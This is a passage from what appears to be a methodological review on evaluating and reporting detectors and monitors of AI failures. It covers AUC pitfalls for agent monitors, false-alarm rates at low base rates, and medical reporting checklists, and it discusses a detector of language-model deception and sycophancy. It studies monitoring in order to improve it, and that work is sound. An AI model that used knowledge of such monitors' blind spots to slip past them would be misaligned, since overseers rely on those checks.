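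Li and colleagues label whole answers in *OpenHalDet* because smaller units are hard to define consistently across tasks such as summarizing, writing code and giving instructions to software tools. With whole-answer labels, ordinary words don't count as separate test cases, but the labels can't show whether a detector finds the false part of an answer.

### Late steps that look unusual

Detectors that monitor an agent over time may respond to how long it has been running. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on an agent trained to land a simulated spacecraft. The detectors score each step by how far it departs from normal runs. In each test run, a disturbance such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine begins at step 166 of 500.

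A simple AUC would treat the steps after the disturbance begins as positives and the earlier steps as negatives. But later steps may look different even if nothing goes wrong, for example because the craft is closer to the ground. Mittag and colleagues checked this on undisturbed runs by labelling steps 166 onwards as if there had been a disturbance. These labels are meaningless, yet a detector based on how quickly similar paths diverge had an AUC of 0.812, and five others had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.68.

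One correction subtracts this null AUC from the measured AUC and adds 0.5. But a detector with a null AUC of 0.8 would then get only 0.7 even if it ranked every disturbed step above every earlier one. Mittag and colleagues report this adjusted value as a diagnostic but rely on matched-time AUROC, which takes its negatives from the same steps of an undisturbed run with the same random seed. A detector that responds only to time therefore gets about 0.5.

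The path-divergence detector's average AUC over nine kinds of disturbance fell from 0.901 with the simple method to 0.539 with matched times. The average AUC of PEDM, which predicts the craft's next state and measures the error, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, and PEDM ranked first.

Matched-time AUROC also compares steps from different moments. A disturbed step 170 may be paired with an undisturbed step 490, so a drift in scores over time can add noise, as offsets between groups do. When a disturbance changes how the craft flies, the disturbed and undisturbed runs also diverge. A detector can then score well by detecting that the craft is in an unusual place, without responding to the disturbance itself. Mittag and colleagues include such consequences on purpose, which makes sense for an operator who wants to know that something is wrong, whatever the cause.

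The strength of the disturbance also affects how easy the positives are to detect. For a fault that exaggerated the craft's movements, PEDM's matched-time AUROC rose from 0.608 at the weakest setting to 0.927 at the strongest.

Even at its best, PEDM was slow to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score it had given to any step in a set of undisturbed runs. Across all nine disturbances, it took an average of 272 of a possible 334 steps. A detector based on short-term patterns in the data had a slightly lower matched-time AUROC (0.839) but needed only 49 steps.

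## What should a report of detector performance contain?

A pooled AUC describes one mix of cases, and readers often want to know how the detector would do on another. A useful report therefore gives results for each kind of case, with enough information to combine them in other proportions. It should contain:

1. The intended use: where the detector will run, what it scores (a message, a conversation or an agent's whole run), what it can see, and what happens to the cases it flags.
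2. The rule for candidate cases, and whether the researchers fixed it before they saw any scores.
3. The source and date of each kind of negative, the number tested, and its expected share of deployment traffic. Positives need the same description.
4. Every exclusion, in the order applied, with the number of positives and negatives it removed.
5. The threshold, and the cases the researchers used to choose it.
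6. AUC and FPR for each kind of negative and TPR for each kind of positive, with confidence intervals.
7. The pooled AUC, FPR and precision, with the proportions behind them.

A report should define the kinds of negatives, like the candidate rule, without using the detector's scores. For example, it could define a "sensitive" reply as one that names a dangerous substance, which a person or a simple program can check.

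### A worked table

Suppose the chat company tests a detector for a service that produces a million replies a day, 100 of them harmful. A random sample of traffic suggests that 95% of the harmless replies are ordinary and 5% are sensitive. The table gives the test results and the number of alarms to expect each day.

| Kind of reply | Tested | Flagged | Share flagged (95% interval) | AUC | Share of harmless traffic | Alarms a day |
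|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmless | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% (0.06% to 0.15%) | 0.999 | 95% | 950 |
| Sensitive, harmless | 2,000 | 160 | 8% (6.9% to 9.3%) | 0.80 | 5% | 4,000 |
| All harmless, in traffic proportions | 22,000 | 180 | 0.5% (0.42% to 0.57%) | 0.989 | 100% | 4,950 |
| Harmful | 200 | 140 | 70% (63% to 76%) | – | – | 70 |

Only 70 of about 5,020 alarms are correct, so precision is 1.4%. Sensitive replies are 5% of harmless traffic but cause 81% of the false alarms.

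Halving the FPR on sensitive replies would raise precision to 2.3%, whereas eliminating every false alarm on ordinary replies would raise it only to 1.7%. The developers could not have used the pooled AUC of 0.989 and FPR of 0.5% to decide which kind of reply to work on.

A reader with a different service can recalculate the pooled figures. Here is the same detector where sensitive replies make up 20% of harmless traffic, with precision at three base rates:

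| Sensitive share | AUC | FPR | Precision, 1 harmful in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.989 | 0.5% | 12% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 0.959 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 0.41% | 0.04% |

AUC falls by only 0.03, but the number of false alarms more than triples, to about 16,800 a day at the middle base rate.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends giving precision over a range of base rates, because people rarely know the true one. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 0.1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4% when one interaction in a thousand is an attack. It suggests separate figures where base rates differ, for instance between types of caller request. An operator can raise the base rate by running the check only before important decisions, such as large money transfers.

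### Reweighting a test to match traffic

The company tested more sensitive replies than their 5% share would have given, because most of the false alarms come from them. Counted without weights, the 22,000 harmless replies give an FPR of 0.82% and an AUC of 0.981. To get the figures for deployment traffic, the company gives each tested reply of kind j the weight

$$w_j = \frac{q_j}{n_j}$$

where $q_j$ is that kind's share of harmless traffic and $n_j$ is the number tested. An ordinary reply then counts 1.9 times as much as a sensitive one. The weighted share of harmless replies flagged is the pooled FPR, and the same weights give the pooled ROC curve and its area. For AUC, this is the mixture formula again.

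The shares are estimates too. If the company found 50 sensitive replies in a random sample of 1,000 harmless ones, the true share could be from 3.8% to 6.5%, which would put the pooled FPR between 0.40% and 0.61%. This range is wider than the table's interval, which was calculated as if the shares were known.

Reweighting also assumes that the tested replies of each kind resemble the real ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* warns that deliberately difficult benign scenarios may cause more false alarms than typical traffic. It recommends calculating precision from error rates that reflect the deployment's traffic.

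Reweighting the results cannot correct for a kind of case that the test left out. Suppose 1% of harmless replies are violent role-play, which the company never tested. If the detector flags 30% of these role-play replies, the true FPR is 0.8% instead of the estimated 0.5%.

### How many cases does a low false-positive rate need?

*Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a review of network intrusion detectors, distinguishes the smallest change in FPR that a test can measure from the upper bound on FPR that the test can support. With 500 negatives, each false alarm raises the measured FPR by 0.2 percentage points, but a test with no false alarms doesn't show that the true FPR is below 0.2%.

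If the true FPR is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent negatives is $(1-f)^n$. The upper 95% bound on the FPR is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 500 negatives the bound is 0.6%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a language model. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts might still give them to up to 0.57% of similar prompts. With 2,100 prompts, the upper bound is 0.14%. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 313 prompts will find no harmful answers 73% of the time.

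Choosing a threshold from a small sample has the same difficulty. Suppose the company wants an FPR of 1% and has 200 harmless calibration prompts. It sets the threshold at the second-highest score, so that two of the 200 are flagged. The true FPR at that threshold has a 95% range of about 0.1% to 2.8%. With 100,000 harmless prompts a day, that is about 120 to 2,800 false alarms. This range assumes that the calibration prompts come from the same traffic. A threshold set on Dolly prompts can be wrong by more.

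A cautious operator might set the threshold at the highest calibration score and flag only cases above it. Even then, the operator needs at least 299 independent normal cases to be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 1%, according to *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026). With 150 cases, the operator can claim at the same confidence only that the FPR is at most about 2%.

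To estimate a low FPR, rather than only bound it, takes many more cases. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) gives the planning rule

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 f}$$

where f is the target FPR and r is the acceptable relative error. To measure an FPR of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value, a company needs 64,000 negatives. An FPR of 1% needs 6,400. In both cases the test should produce about 64 false alarms, which is an easy number to remember when judging someone else's result. The company's FPR on ordinary replies rests on only 20.

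Harmless cases are usually easy to collect, but positives may not be, and adding harmless cases doesn't make a TPR estimate more precise. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 labelled positives give a 95% interval of about ±8.5 percentage points if the true TPR is 85%, and notes that finding 100 may be the main difficulty when positives are rare.

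### When test cases are related

All these calculations assume independent cases, but test sets often contain several versions of the same request, several answers to one question or many turns from one conversation. Suppose the company writes 100 harmless requests and has a language model rephrase each one ten times. If the detector usually treats all ten versions alike, the 1,000 prompts contain little more information than the 100 requests.

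The company can allow for this by resampling whole groups. It draws 100 requests at random with replacement, keeps all ten versions of each, and recalculates the AUC. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. Resampling individual prompts instead would make the interval too narrow.

Resampling doesn't help if the test produced no false alarms, since every resample will also have none. The rule of three still works if n is the number of requests. The bound is then 3%, ten times what the company would get by counting prompts.

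### Reporting standards from medicine

Medical researchers have had checklists for this kind of report since 2003. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, published the current general list for studies of diagnostic accuracy, with 30 items. Several items have a direct equivalent for AI detectors:

| STARD 2015 item | Equivalent for the chat company |
|---|---|
| Intended use and clinical role of the test | The service, the detector's place among other filters, and what follows an alarm |
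| Eligibility criteria | The rule for candidate cases |
| Consecutive, random or convenience series | Whether replies are a random sample of traffic or come from a public collection |
| Threshold, and whether it was set in advance | The same |
| Handling of indeterminate results | Disputed labels, refusals and failed runs |
| Severity of disease in those who have it | Kinds of harmful reply, from blatant to subtle |
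| Alternative diagnoses in those without the disease | Kinds of harmless reply |
| Results of the test set against the true diagnosis | Replies flagged and not flagged, by label and kind |

The item on alternative diagnoses is the least familiar in machine learning. A medical paper that reports it gives the total number of people without appendicitis, say 200, and how many of them had each alternative diagnosis, such as kidney stones or food poisoning. Readers can then see how many hard negatives there were.

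STARD 2015 also includes a flow diagram, which *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* describes as showing how many patients remained at each stage, who was excluded and why, and how the test results were distributed. The chat company's diagram might start with 22,800 replies, remove 300 duplicates and 300 on which annotators disagreed, and end with the 22,200 in the worked table. The company should add the detector's verdicts on the disputed replies, so that readers can recalculate the results with those replies included.

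A newer version, STARD-AI, covers medical tests that use AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added or modified 18 items. Under STARD-AI, researchers list their inclusion and exclusion criteria for both patients and data, in the order they applied them. They also report whether the data match the distribution of the disease expected in the test's intended population.

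The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. Under its definition, evaluation data should represent the people on whom doctors will use the model. The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* includes the target population, the model's purpose and its intended users. A related guideline, TRIPOD-Cluster, covers data in which patients belong to groups such as hospitals, and would suit tests that group many answers under each question.

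*QUADAS-3* (2026) instead helps reviewers of published studies judge how far to trust each result. The University of Bristol lists four areas in which reviewers look for bias: participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. Before assessing any study, reviewers describe the ideal trial for their question. For the chat company, that trial might use a random sample of live replies, all labelled by experts who can't see the scores, and a threshold fixed in advance. Reviewers of AI detectors could also describe an ideal trial and then note where each published test falls short of it.

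Some problems with AI detectors have no close medical equivalent. Attackers can rewrite their prompts once they know how a detector works, but tumours don't change in response to a published test. Companies also update their models often, so a report should give the versions of both the detector and the model it monitors. A detector's TPR may count whole runs while its FPR counts turns, as in *AgentDecept*, whereas a medical study usually counts patients.

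A checklist doesn't guarantee a complete report. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of ultrasound in acute care reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which the 2003 version of the checklist improved reporting by only 1.4 items. Journals that want complete reports will probably have to require them.

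### A detector tested on 44 benchmarks

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, stated many of their rules. They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, as a detector of ten kinds of failure in language models, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. They used 44 existing benchmarks and gave Jev no labelled examples. Jev had a median AUC of 0.886 with one general question per benchmark, over the 31 benchmarks where that form of question applied.

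One paper counts an abstention as "not flagged" when calculating F1, a combination of precision and recall, and compares AUCs only for methods that score at least 90% of cases. Both rules are clear, but the second allows a large error. Suppose a test has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and a detector abstains on 20 of the positives. It still scores 90% of cases, and its AUC on those cases is 0.90. If the system lets the 20 through, they belong at the bottom of the ranking, and the AUC falls to 0.72. A report should therefore give abstentions separately for positives and negatives.

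Guo and colleagues left six benchmarks out of their summary figures because each had fewer than five cases of one class. Excluding them is reasonable, but five is a low minimum, because an AUC of 0.886 has a standard error of about 0.1 with 5 positives and 95 negatives. Taking the median over many benchmarks reduces the influence of a few noisy values. Guo and colleagues also computed confidence intervals by resampling groups of related items.

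Two other parts of their protocol are worth copying. When they tried many questions, they chose the best on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Measured this way, more specific questions improved the AUC by only 0.006, and choosing the questions on the test items would have overstated performance by 0.008. They also recorded which inputs a real monitor could have. Giving Jev a list of the secrets that counted as leaks in one benchmark raised its AUC from 0.79 to 0.95, but that list is part of how the benchmark defines its positives.

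The source of the labels may also matter. Jev's median AUC was 0.949 on 20 benchmarks with unvalidated labels, most of them assigned by language models, and 0.872 on 8 benchmarks with validated labels. The two sets contain different benchmarks, so they may also differ in difficulty.

An operator would still need figures that AUC and F1 can't provide. F1 depends on the base rate, so the detector in the worked table would have an F1 of 0.82 in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies in the same mix, but 0.03 on the service itself. Jev's average probability differed from the true share of positives by a median of 12.5 percentage points across benchmarks, so 0.5 was often a poor threshold. Guo and colleagues found that using ten labelled cases to set the threshold raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793, though it didn't help on benchmarks with validated labels. But on a service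 with one harmful reply in 10,000, ten random replies would almost certainly all be harmless.

### A higher AUC but fewer cases found

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had AI coding agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. They tested the resulting models on a million flights, half of them late. To show the practical effect of a difference in AUC, they calculated the results of two of these models for a team that has a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, and can review only the highest-scoring cases.

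| Cases reviewed a month | Positives found, AUC 0.7695 | Positives found, AUC 0.7471 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 562 | 603 |
| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 |
| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 |

If the team can do 5,000 reviews, it would find 41 more positives using the model with the lower AUC. The FPR at that point is only about 0.4%, and this part of the ROC curve hardly affects the AUC.

The calculation compares only one pair of models, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka call it illustrative. It shows that the models' order can reverse, but not how often that happens with detectors of harmful content or deception. It also assumes that only the base rate differs between the test cases and the team's cases.

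Their own data show that that assumption can fail from one year to the next. The agents tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the test flights were also from 2006. On those test flights, the programs that followed the rules raised the AUC by an average of 0.028 over the original program. On flights from 2007, the average gain was only 0.009, and 33 of the 446 programs did worse than the original.

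A team choosing a detector could ask how many positives it finds at the team's own review capacity, on cases more recent than those used for tuning. If the developers don't know that capacity, they can report results for several capacities, as in this table, or publish the score, label, kind and date of every test case so that each team can calculate the number itself.
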